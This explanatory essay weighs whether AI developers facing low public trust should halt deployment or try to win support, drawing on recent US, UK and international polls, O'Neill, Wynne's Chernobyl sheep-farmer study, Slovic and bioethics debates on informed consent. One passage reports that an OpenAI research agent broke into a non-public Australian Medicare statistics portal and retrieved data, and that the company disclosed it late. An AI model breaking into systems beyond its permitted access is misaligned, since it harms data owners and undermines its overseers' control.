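# Low public trust in AI developers: whether to halt deployment or build support

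## The question, its terms and the polls on AI developers

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to deploy each new system, which means making it available outside the team that built it. Low public trust complicates that decision. Suppose a finished system passes all of the company's own safety tests and breaks no law, but most people in the country tell pollsters that they do not trust the company. The company could release the system anyway or hold it back. It could also try to change people's minds, give them some say or let outsiders check its work before releasing it. Bioethicists, technology assessors and organisers of public consultations have argued for decades over the same choice with other technologies.

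### The options and who chooses among them

Each option makes sense only on some assumption about the distrust.

| Response | What the developer does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Deploys as planned | The distrust is mistaken, or has no bearing on whether release is right |
| Persuade | Campaigns to change people's minds | People lack information that would reassure them |
| Engage | Organises an exchange with members of the public, such as a consultation or a citizens' assembly | People know something the developer has missed, or have a claim to a say |
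| Accept outside checks | Submits to audits, testing or licensing by an independent body | People doubt the developer's word but would believe someone else's |
| Pause | Holds the system back until a date or on a stated condition | Time, or some particular step, could change the answer |
| Withdraw | Gives up the deployment for good | No foreseeable step would change it |

Pausing and withdrawing are both ways to halt deployment, and a pause that binds a whole field is called a moratorium. A company can also combine options, for example by pausing until an outside laboratory has finished its tests, or by deploying to a few hundred customers while it consults everyone else.

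Where the law requires no licence, the developer decides whether to release a system. Because it profits from release, it is not an impartial judge. It can also halt only its own release, and a rival that is less cautious may put out something similar a month later. A regulator can stop every company within its borders, but blocking a release is coercion, so the regulator owes the company a justification that the company would not owe itself. The same level of distrust might therefore be a good enough reason for a firm to wait but not for the state to force it to. In the United States, the choice lies largely with the firms for now. President Trump argued at a summit with technology companies in autumn 2026 that they should "self-regulate", according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

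### Trust and its relatives

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. People often leave out the X, which causes confusion. Someone may trust an AI company to supply a working spreadsheet formula but not to keep a medical question private, so "do you trust AI companies?" has no single answer unless the X is specified. Here public trust means the public's willingness to rely on a developer to act competently and with regard for the public's interests. A company can do better on one of these than on the other. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results of a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026. In that survey, 24% agreed that AI companies are innovative and their technology impressive, but only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products may do.

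A developer is trustworthy if it deserves people's reliance, whatever they believe about it. A fraudulent investment adviser with contented clients has their trust but does not deserve it. People do not yet trust a careful new laboratory they have never heard of, even though it deserves their trust. Pollsters can measure trust but not trustworthiness, and what distrust proves about a developer is a separate question.

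Acceptance means tolerating or using a technology, which people can do without trusting its maker. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) describes a Gallup survey from spring 2026 in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. Just 3% of all adults had "a great deal" of confidence in AI's financial expertise. About eight in ten adults had at least some confidence in human advisers, but only about a third of those seeking advice went to one. Cost is part of the reason, especially among the young. What people use depends on price and convenience as well as trust.

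Support means wanting the deployment to go ahead, and many people use AI without wanting that. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a junior-high teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments. But she is deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated that the government lets the companies "do whatever they want".

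Consent is narrower still, because only the affected person can give it, for a particular use, knowing roughly what that use involves and having a real chance to refuse. A patient may support her hospital's purchase of software that reads scans and still refuse to let it read her own. Acceptance can easily be mistaken for consent. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The search companies put the summaries there, and reading one hardly amounts to agreeing to have them there.

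The B in the relation also varies, and may be the system, the company that made it, or the regulator that is supposed to oversee the company. A person might rely on a chatbot's arithmetic, suspect the company of selling the conversation, and doubt that any official would notice. If anything, Americans trust the regulator least. Gottfried and her Pew colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

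Confidence in government regulation seems to depend heavily on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House changed hands, the share of Republicans without such confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats without it rose from 54% to 74%. Official approval of AI may therefore not reassure the public. Still, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% of Americans favoured strict regulation of AI because of its risks, and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

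### What pollsters have asked, and the answers

Pew's question about confidence in companies is close to the definition of public trust above. The share of people who lacked confidence was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but the parties diverged. Among Republicans it fell from 60% to 53%, while among Democrats it rose from 59% to 65%.

The better-known Bentley University-Gallup survey measures trust in businesses in general. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Because these businesses include banks that screen loan applications with purchased software, as well as supermarkets, the figure is only a loose measure of trust in the handful of companies that build the most capable systems.

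Results are more favourable when pollsters name those companies. Laughlin's May survey asked who can be trusted to use AI responsibly, and "AI companies" as a class scored minus 14, meaning that the share who said no exceeded the share who said yes by 14 points. Morning Consult also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing", and the average across ten leading AI brands in April 2026 was plus 8.5. The same pollster could therefore report in the same spring that Americans distrust AI companies and that, on balance, they trust them. The two questions differ both in who is being trusted (B) and in what they are trusted to do (X). The brand scores should also be read with caution because, on average, 58% of respondents had no opinion of a given brand, and 73% had no opinion of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

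Anthropic nonetheless ranked 15th in the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of the most visible brands in America, according to Axios. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ranked 68th. OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's differed by one point. Presumably only people with some view of a company can rate its reputation, so Anthropic's high rank is compatible with the 73%. The gap between the two firms matters more than either rank, because it means a developer can't tell from reports of "low trust in AI companies" whether the phrase describes its own standing.

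The figure that newspapers quote most often measures concern about AI in general, not about any company. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (exact wording and latest results in Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of 3,488 adults (margin of error 1.8 points) were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%. It has barely changed since, except among adults under 30, where it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

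Trust is lowest when polls ask about the AI system itself. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March 2026 and asked how much of the time they could trust the information that AI generates. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21% chose "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", and 76% chose "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". "Only some of the time" may simply be a sensible judgement of a chatbot's accuracy and need not express hostility to its maker.

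Polls from the autumn of 2026 gave mixed results. Navigator Research surveyed Americans on 1–5 October and found that 46% were favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable. A month earlier, 42% had been favourable and 51% unfavourable. A swing that large in one month suggests that many people do not hold these views firmly. Among respondents, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and 83% with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly.

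*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Laughlin found a similar pattern in America, where AI ranked tenth for distrust among 198 brand categories and tobacco ranked first. Cigarettes are still legal to sell in both countries, so an industry can lose the public's trust and still be allowed to trade.

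### Use has risen and trust has not followed

Three pollsters have tracked both use and trust, with similar results on use.

| Source | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | Use chatbots: 33% in 2024, 49% in 2026 | Not confident in AI companies: 59% in both years |
| Quinnipiac University | Have used AI to research a topic: 37% in April 2025, 51% in March 2026 | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time: 21% in 2026, largely unchanged from 2025 |
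| Laughlin (Morning Consult) | Use chatbots: 31% in May 2024, 49% in April 2026 | Do not trust AI at all: 27% in August 2025, 36% in May 2026 |

Pew changed the wording of its question on use between the two surveys, so the increase it found is approximate, though the other two series make it believable. Trust fell markedly only in Morning Consult's series. Gallup's measure fell four points after two years of gradual improvement, and the Pew and Quinnipiac measures are flat. These results give limited support to the claim, often made by commentators, that trust is falling as use rises. YouGov also found adoption growing in Britain, where 20% of adults said their trust in AI had increased over the past year, 24% said it had decreased, and half said it had stayed the same.

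Many Americans use AI without trusting it. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026) for *The Economist*, 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it not much or not at all, so at least a fifth had used it and distrusted it. Work may explain part of this. Daily professional use in America rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), and some of those workers may have had little choice. Others probably use AI for things that matter little or that they can check. Neither user numbers nor distrust is therefore enough to prove whether people support deployment or want the product gone.

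### Whose trust is low

The distrust is far from universal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from a Stanford University institute, includes a survey by the polling firm Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In the survey, 31% of Americans said they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 39% in Britain, 81% in Singapore and 54% on average. The wording of the question affects the results a lot. When Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries the same spring, about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of Americans expressed trust.

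Morning Consult tracks trust in a product, ChatGPT, in 28 countries. Net trust, the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it, is 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Sweden and the Netherlands score slightly below Britain, which doesn't quite fit Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. Among the 15 countries for which he gives a trend, trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia in the year to April 2026. Some of the very high scores may partly reflect who answers. Stanford HAI cautions, about a different international survey, that online samples in emerging economies lean towards urban and well-educated people.

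In Laughlin's survey, US adults in households earning $100,000 or more gave AI companies a net score of plus 11, while those earning under $50,000 gave minus 22. Nearly half of rural Americans, and nearly half of those over 65, did not trust AI at all, roughly twice the rate among city dwellers and millennials. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

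A developer that releases a system on the web reaches people in many countries on the same day. If distrust is a reason to delay deployment, someone must decide whose distrust counts, including whether poorer Americans' doubts should hold back a product that most Nigerians with an opinion of it already trust.

### Distrust and the wish to halt

Few pollsters have asked whether a particular deployment should stop. Most ask about the pace of the whole field, and respondents reliably favor slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) describes a December 2025 survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement, with little agreement on who should regulate. The wording of the options sometimes makes caution very easy to choose. In Axios' *Americans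 to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, and the alternative was to move fast and make mistakes. Someone can choose the slower option without objecting to the release of a system that has passed its tests. Support for an outright stop appears mainly in questions about much more powerful systems. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

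Laughlin's May survey offers the most direct comparison between distrust and the wish to halt, because the same people answered both questions. About 63% trusted AI only a little or not at all, but 21% agreed that AI cannot be trusted for most tasks and should be avoided. The largest group, 29%, wanted slow adoption for select tasks, 24% wanted adoption for many tasks with some caution, and 11% wanted wide adoption. On these numbers, most people who distrust AI are not asking for it to be withdrawn, and they seem to want limits on where AI is used and how fast it is adopted.

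Quinnipiac did ask about an AI data centre in the respondent's own community, and 65% were against it with 24% in favour. The pollsters then read the opponents a list of possible reasons, which did not include distrust of the company. Of these opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise.

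## Whether low trust shows that a developer is unsafe

A developer that most people distrust may well deserve that distrust. If it does, its safety tests are less reliable than they appear, because the staff who ran them may have been careless or had reason to make the results look good. On this view, low trust counts against deployment because it is evidence that the developer may be unsafe. The strength of that evidence depends on why people distrust the developer.

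### Well-placed trust

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), extracts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to place trust "with good judgement", giving it to those who deserve it and refusing it to everyone else. She rejects the aim of simply increasing trust, which is what politicians and companies worried about low trust usually want. People who put their savings into pyramid schemes have plenty of trust and would be better off with less. Her paper *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) criticises pollsters for measuring attitudes to a whole profession or industry without asking whether its members deserve them, which means nobody can use the results to decide whom to trust.

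So distrust, too, can be right or wrong, and it can be reasonable but still mistaken. Suppose a new laboratory publishes nothing about how it tests its systems. Outsiders have no grounds for relying on it, and O'Neill says that people who cannot check a source often withhold trust reasonably. Their distrust is warranted because it fits the evidence they have, even if the laboratory is scrupulous. Conversely, someone who distrusts every company on principle will be right about the dishonest ones by accident.

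A developer can dispel distrust that is warranted but mistaken by supplying the missing evidence. If the distrust is correct, more evidence will only confirm it, and the developer has to change its practices.

### Distrust as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to say how strong a warning distrust gives. Write U for "the developer is untrustworthy" and D for "the public distrusts it". Then:

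P(U given D) = P(D given U) × P(U) ÷ [P(D given U) × P(U) + P(D given not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose that 30 of 100 developers are untrustworthy. In a suspicious country, the public distrusts 90% of the untrustworthy developers (27) and 60% of the trustworthy ones (42). Of the 69 developers it distrusts, 27 are untrustworthy, so learning that the public distrusts a developer raises the chance that the developer is untrustworthy from 30% to only 39%. In a more discerning country, the public distrusts 80% of the untrustworthy developers (24) and 20% of the trustworthy ones (14), so learning of its distrust raises the chance to 63%.

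| | Suspicious public | Discerning public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of untrustworthy developers it distrusts | 90% | 80% |
| Share of trustworthy developers it distrusts | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a developer it distrusts is untrustworthy | 39% | 63% |
| Chance that a developer it trusts is untrustworthy | 10% | 10% |

There is far more distrust in the suspicious country, but it is weaker evidence. Distrust is informative only as far as it discriminates, which here means how much likelier people are to distrust a bad developer than a good one: one and a half times as likely in the first country and four times in the second. If people distrusted both kinds equally often, a poll would reveal nothing about any developer, however high the figure. The last row of the table is more surprising. Where almost everyone is suspicious, a developer that has nonetheless won people's trust has passed a hard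 test, and the chance that it is untrustworthy falls to 10%. (A gifted fraud would spoil this result, and O'Neill points out that con artists cultivate trust in order to abuse it.)

These rates are invented. Measuring the real ones would require an independent list of trustworthy AI developers, which would make the polls unnecessary. But the example does show why polls that rate companies separately are more useful than a single figure for "AI companies". A gap between two companies, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in the Axios ranking, could reflect a difference in how careful they are, which a single figure can't show.

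An untrustworthy developer is also not necessarily an unsafe one, since a shady firm may sell a harmless product, and honest and careful people sometimes build dangerous things. Suppose that a release by an untrustworthy developer has a 10% chance of doing serious harm, and a release by a trustworthy one 2%. Before the poll, the overall chance of serious harm is 4.4%. Distrust from the suspicious public raises it to 5.1%, and distrust from the discerning public raises it to 7.1%. Even good evidence about a developer's character therefore changes the estimate of danger less than a direct test of the system might.

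### What people are in a position to judge

Very few people can assess how a company trained a model, but the rest can still notice whether the company's predictions come true and whether it admits its mistakes. The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) is the best-known study of lay people making such judgments. It reports interviews with hill sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

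Scientists and ministers at first dismissed the fallout as negligible. On 20 June 1986 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for what it said would be about three weeks. In July it extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks had seemed enough. Lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days, and officials assumed that the soil would lock up the rest before it could get into new grass. That assumption came from research on lowland clay, but the fells are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing through the grass into the sheep. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after they began.

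The farmers knew a lot about sheep, though no radiochemistry. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, the farmers objected that hill sheep lose condition if they cannot roam, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but the farmers knew there was too little of it. Some farmers who delayed their sales on official advice lost their compensation as a result.

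Many farmers went further and suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site next door, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread contamination and officials had kept much of the story secret. Government scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes identified Chernobyl as the source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers' suspicion, based on a grievance nearly thirty years old, was partly right, though those who blamed Sellafield for all of the caesium were wrong. Wynne also found that farmers accused the scientists of having known the truth all along and also of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance, which can't both be literally true. The farmers seem to have been better at judging how far to rely on official confidence than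 at judging what officials were hiding.

The farmers were also selective about whom they distrusted, like the discerning public in the example above. According to Nisbet, they came to trust a research institute whose scientists lived locally, spoke plainly and were open about what they did not know. They trusted local officials they knew, too, but still deeply distrusted the central ministry.

Wynne's study does not show that public distrust is generally justified. The farmers had dealt with the scientists in person, had watched them take readings, and had a trade that bore directly on the question. A respondent to a national poll on AI usually has none of these advantages, and most Americans do not even recognise the names of the leading chief executives. Wynne also studied a case in which the experts were wrong, and one such case can't show how often lay doubts are sound. It does give a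 reason to listen to groups with similar advantages, such as nurses who use a diagnostic system every day, even when they cannot explain how it works.

Outsiders can judge some of a developer's conduct once they learn of it, as in a recent case involving OpenAI. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. OpenAI did not notify the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, when it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The company said it had found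 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The incident's direct effects were minor, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies that don't report such incidents "rapidly".

OpenAI took eight weeks to record the breach, which bears on its competence, and another four to report it, which bears on its candour. Both are relevant to whether the company deserves trust, and people can weigh them without technical training. But the government caused some of the delay. The agency's staff did not open the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australians who distrusted OpenAI in the spring could not have known about any of this. Their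 distrust may have been correct, but the breach does not show that they had good grounds for it. The breach also has limited bearing on deployment, because it involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and withholding the next product would not have stopped that agent.

### Distrust that has little to do with the developer

Distrust is poor evidence that a developer is unsafe because it has other causes, which raise the share of trustworthy developers that the public distrusts. People carry some distrust over from earlier dealings with other institutions. Someone misled by a bank or a social media company may expect the same from an AI company. Inherited distrust can be informative, as it was for the Cumbrian farmers, because secrecy in 1957 did bear on what officials said in 1986. But both occasions involved the same nuclear site and much the same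 official habits. Past misconduct is weaker evidence about a new developer that has less in common with the institution responsible.

Partisan distrust is easier to spot. In the Pew surveys, Republicans' and Democrats' views of the same companies moved in opposite directions, but the companies can hardly have become both more and less trustworthy by the same standard. The more likely explanation is that the change of president altered how people in each party saw an industry close to the White House.

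Distrust of one AI company also spreads to others. After OpenAI's breach, scrutiny in Australia extended to AI companies generally and to approvals for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). A rule that covers every company makes sense because any company's agents might do the same thing, but it doesn't follow that a rival took weeks to report a break-in. What OpenAI did provides some evidence about the technology, and perhaps about the industry's habits, but very little about a rival's honesty.

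Bad news moved trust much further than good news in an experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) reported in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. Respondents read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each one on its own would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The only favourable item with a large effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down. The sample was narrow. *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), the record of the data, describes the respondents as whoever was available, mostly students at the University of Oregon. They were also predicting their own reactions to a plant that didn't exist, which people may not do well.

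The asymmetry need not be irrational, and Slovic does not blame conflicts over risk on public ignorance. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a plant's managers are untrustworthy. Suppose also that 99% of plants with trustworthy managers get through a year without an accident, compared with 95% of plants with untrustworthy ones. A year without an accident then lowers the chance that the managers are untrustworthy only from 30% to 29%, because such a year is likely either way. Now suppose that 2% of trustworthy managers are ever caught lying to an inspector, compared with 20% of untrustworthy ones. News of such a lie raises the chance from 30% to 81%, so a sensible person would react far more strongly to the lie than to the year without an accident.

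Over the years, though, the asymmetry can reduce trust in companies that deserve it. A trustworthy company with a 5% chance of a damaging story each year has a 40% chance of at least one within a decade. If people rarely forgive, the public will eventually distrust a large share of good companies because they have been in the news for a long time. Candour makes this worse, because companies that look for their own failures and report them create damaging stories. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records and reported it, though late. A company that never searched its records would have had no such story. A regulator that treated every drop in trust as proof of bad conduct would therefore give companies a reason not to search their records.

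### Whether people who use a product distrust its maker

O'Neill doubts that polls measure distrust at all. "Expressions of mistrust that are divorced from action come cheap", she says, and people often act as if they trust what they say they distrust. They tell pollsters that they don't trust hospital consultants, then complain when their operation is late. People who seriously distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, and people who seriously distrust the drug companies turn to other remedies, but most people do neither. O'Neill concludes that people who have alternatives and stay with a supplier trust it, whatever they say. If the same is true of AI, the many Americans who use chatbots but report distrusting them are mostly expressing a mood, and the polls are a weaker warning to developers than they appear.

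In *Trust me, I'm a researcher!*, a paper on trust in medical research, Kerasidou (2016) replies that acting as if one trusts someone is different from trusting them. An army that surrenders to avoid certain death puts itself at its enemy's mercy, but it hardly trusts the enemy. Kerasidou argues that trust must be voluntary and include a belief that the other party bears one goodwill, whereas reliance requires only a prediction of what the other party will do. People who take a company's pills may not believe in its goodwill but still expect not to be poisoned, because they trust the system that regulates the company.

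The reply is persuasive about medicines, but its last part applies poorly to AI in the United States, where people have even less confidence in the government to regulate AI than in the companies to behave responsibly. American users can't all be relying on a regulator. Some may rely on the product without thinking about its maker. That would fit the philosopher Karen Jones's view, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, which she says include firms.

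How much people's use of AI reveals about their trust therefore depends on how much choice they had. Someone who compares several chatbots, pays for one and pastes in her medical records presumably trusts its maker to some extent. A clerk who uses an assistant because her employer built it into the office software hasn't shown whether she trusts its maker. The security expert Schneier expected the clerk's position to become normal. He wrote in *AI and Trust* (2023) that people often have no choice but to entrust themselves to powerful companies, and that the same would be true with AI.

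O'Neill accepts part of this. Where people cannot opt out, she says, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or distrust. That leaves only what they say, and she sees no reason to rely on it, since words are unreliable even when people have a choice. She seems to dismiss their words too quickly. A man who says he distrusts the water company may still drink its water because he thinks the risk is too small to justify the price of bottled water. In that case, his words describe the company accurately even though he keeps drinking its water.

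When an AI system can harm people whether or not they use it, the developer's user numbers don't show that the people at risk trust the developer. No Australian agreed to let an OpenAI agent into the Medicare portal, and giving up ChatGPT would not have kept the agent out.

### The cost of misplaced distrust

Misplaced distrust, meaning distrust of a party that deserves trust, does harm, so a developer or regulator cannot safely treat all distrust as justified. People who refuse a sound product go without its benefits, or buy a worse one from a company they have not yet learned to distrust. O'Neill describes a slower effect on professionals who do honest work and constantly hear that nobody believes them. Their morale falls, they may turn cynical, and eventually the public would have real grounds for mistrust.

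*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) examines such harms in a different setting, where AI systems wrongly mark people as likely defaulters or benefit cheats. These people become resentful and demoralised, and some come to feel shut out for good. The mistakes are also hard to detect. If officials assume that most claimants are lying, a system that flags many of them appears to be working well. And a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it, so the person turned down never gets the chance to show that the decision was wrong.

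The comparison with a developer is loose, because an AI company has lawyers and lobbyists, and its hurt feelings matter much less than those of a family that has lost its benefits. But two of the mechanisms also apply to developers. A company that gets no credit for careful testing has less reason to pay for it. And if the company never releases a system, there will be no record of ordinary use that might have answered the doubts.

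A decision-maker has to weigh the harm of misplaced trust against the harm of misplaced distrust. In the simplest case, the only options are to release or to halt. If p is the chance that the developer is untrustworthy, halting is the better choice when p × (the harm from misplaced trust) is greater than (1 − p) × (the harm from misplaced distrust). At the starting chance of 30%, misplaced trust would have to be more than 2.3 times as harmful as misplaced distrust to justify a halt. After distrust from the suspicious public has raised the chance to 39%, that threshold falls to about 1.6 times. After distrust from the discerning public has raised it to 63%, the threshold is about 0.6 times, so a halt can be justified even if misplaced trust is the less harmful mistake. The same poll result can therefore justify a halt in one country and not in another, depending on how well the respondents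 can tell good developers from bad.

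## The argument from public trust in bioethics

Distrust can matter even when it is poor evidence about a developer's safety. If people avoid a product because they distrust its maker, they lose any benefit it would have given them, even if the maker has been careful. Bioethicists have used similar reasoning since the 1990s to defend rules on medical treatment and research, and they have also found many of its faults.

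### Why bioethicists turned to trust

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service watched the progress of untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors deceived the men about the purpose of the study and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. That was a terrible wrong to those men, and bioethicists later pointed to a further harm to people who had never been near Tuskegee. The philosopher Nir Eyal's *Using informed consent to save trust* (2014) cites research linking African Americans' mistrust of medicine to fewer visits to doctors, lower rates of organ donation and less willingness to join trials. When fewer Black patients join trials, doctors learn less about how diseases and drugs affect them. Eyal traces the mistrust to slavery and continuing inequality as well as to Tuskegee.

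*Trust: The Fragile Foundation of Contemporary Biomedical Research* (Kass, Sugarman and colleagues, 1996) draws on interviews with patients who had taken part in research. The interviews, conducted for a federal inquiry into radiation experiments on humans, suggested that patients often relied on a doctor they trusted to guide the decision. Researchers usually assume instead that patients who know the risks can protect their own interests. Kass and colleagues concluded that doctors, investigators and review boards must make sure that patients' trust is not misplaced.

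They also called maintaining public trust "absolutely crucial to the research enterprise" (quoted in Eyal, 2022). Maintaining trust protects the research, which needs volunteers, whereas making sure that trust is not misplaced protects the patient. According to Eyal's *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines*, by about 2000 bioethicists commonly defended the oversight of research as a way to protect public trust.

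### Eyal's argument and a counterpart for technology

Under the rule of informed consent, doctors may not treat or experiment on a competent adult who has not freely agreed to it with an understanding of the main risks. In his 2014 paper Eyal condensed several writers' defences of the rule into what he called the "trust-promotion argument":

1. People must trust doctors and medical institutions if they are to seek medical advice, follow it and take part in research.
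2. It is therefore usually wrong to put that trust at risk.
3. Coercing, deceiving or manipulating patients puts it seriously at risk.
4. The standard rules of informed consent are therefore justified.

Eyal sets out the argument in order to criticise it. He agrees that trust matters a great deal, but denies that its value can justify the whole rule. A similar argument for halting a technology would run:

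1. A technology does good only if people trust its developer enough to use it, give it their data and support public spending on it.
2. It is therefore usually wrong to put that trust at risk.
3. Deploying the technology while most people distrust its developer puts trust at risk.
4. Deployment should therefore wait.

This AI version of the argument is modelled on Eyal's four steps, but neither Eyal nor the writers he criticises put it forward. It needs stronger support than the medical version because a halt withholds the technology from everyone, including people who trust the developer and want it, whereas informed consent lets a doctor treat every patient who agrees.

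### Whether the benefits depend on trust

Sissela Bok, a philosopher known for her work on lying and one of the writers Eyal criticises, wrote a comment on his paper. In *Why is informed consent important?*, an editorial in the same journal, Roache reports that Bok found the opening premise too strong. Many patients consent to treatment although they distrust their doctors to some extent, and many Americans use AI without trusting it. But some benefits depend on trust. Someone who thinks a company will sell his conversations is unlikely to describe his symptoms to its chatbot, however good its medical advice. The premise is therefore true of only some uses, and anyone who wants to halt a system on this ground would have to show which uses are at stake.

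Medicine depends on trust partly because doctors may not force people to be treated. As Eyal points out, a state that forced its citizens to attend check-ups could manage with much less trust. Most people find that idea repugnant, so they must already believe in something like a right to refuse treatment. The need for trust therefore can't be the whole basis of that right.

Applied to technology, the argument from trust offers the least protection to people who have little say in whether the technology is used. When an employer installs an AI assistant on every desk, or a benefits office uses one to screen claims, the developer can deliver its product without the trust of the people affected.

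Roache adds her own objection that if consent matters only because it leads people to use medicine, anything else that leads them to use it should matter just as much. Her examples are paying patients, which is known to work, comfortable waiting rooms, celebrity endorsements and propaganda that exaggerates how reliable medicine is. Hardly anyone would consider these as important as consent, and some are plainly wrong. Similarly, an AI company that wanted only to keep its users could cut its prices without addressing their doubts.

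### Whether it is wrong to put trust at risk

People can trust doctors too much, and when they do, losing some of that trust is an improvement. Eyal notes that supporters of informed consent acknowledge excessive trust when they criticize patients' past obedience to doctors or worry about volunteers who believe that a trial is meant to cure them. He thinks that defending consent on grounds of trust alone would require showing that distrust was bringing medicine close to collapse, and he finds little evidence of that.

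Excessive trust is a realistic worry with AI too, because chatbots make mistakes. If a new release made its users check more of its answers, they would trust it less and probably be better off.

Bok accepted that endangering trust is usually wrong, but for a broader reason than the one in Eyal's argument. In Roache's summary, Bok regards trust as a "fragile social resource" that people need to cooperate at all, whether or not it leads patients to take their medicine. But she saw no value in trust placed in practitioners who deceive their patients. Eyal answered that nearly all trust has some value, if only because it makes society more stable and patients more likely to follow advice. He conceded that misplaced trust often does more harm than good.

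Eyal and Bok would disagree about a careless company whose product happens to be sound. On Eyal's view, a journalist who exposed the carelessness would destroy something of value, though perhaps with good reason, while on Bok's view nothing of value would be lost. Eyal seems right about the effects, since people who stopped using the product would lose its benefits. But Bok's view is safer for a developer to adopt, because a careless company is badly placed to judge whether the public's trust in it does more good than harm.

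Some distrust comes from prejudice. Eyal cites evidence that atheists may be the most distrusted minority in America, and says a hospital may still hire an openly atheist doctor even if local patients then trust it less. Trust in doctors has also fallen partly because the public is better educated and lives in a more participatory democracy, and nobody would give up either to restore the old deference.

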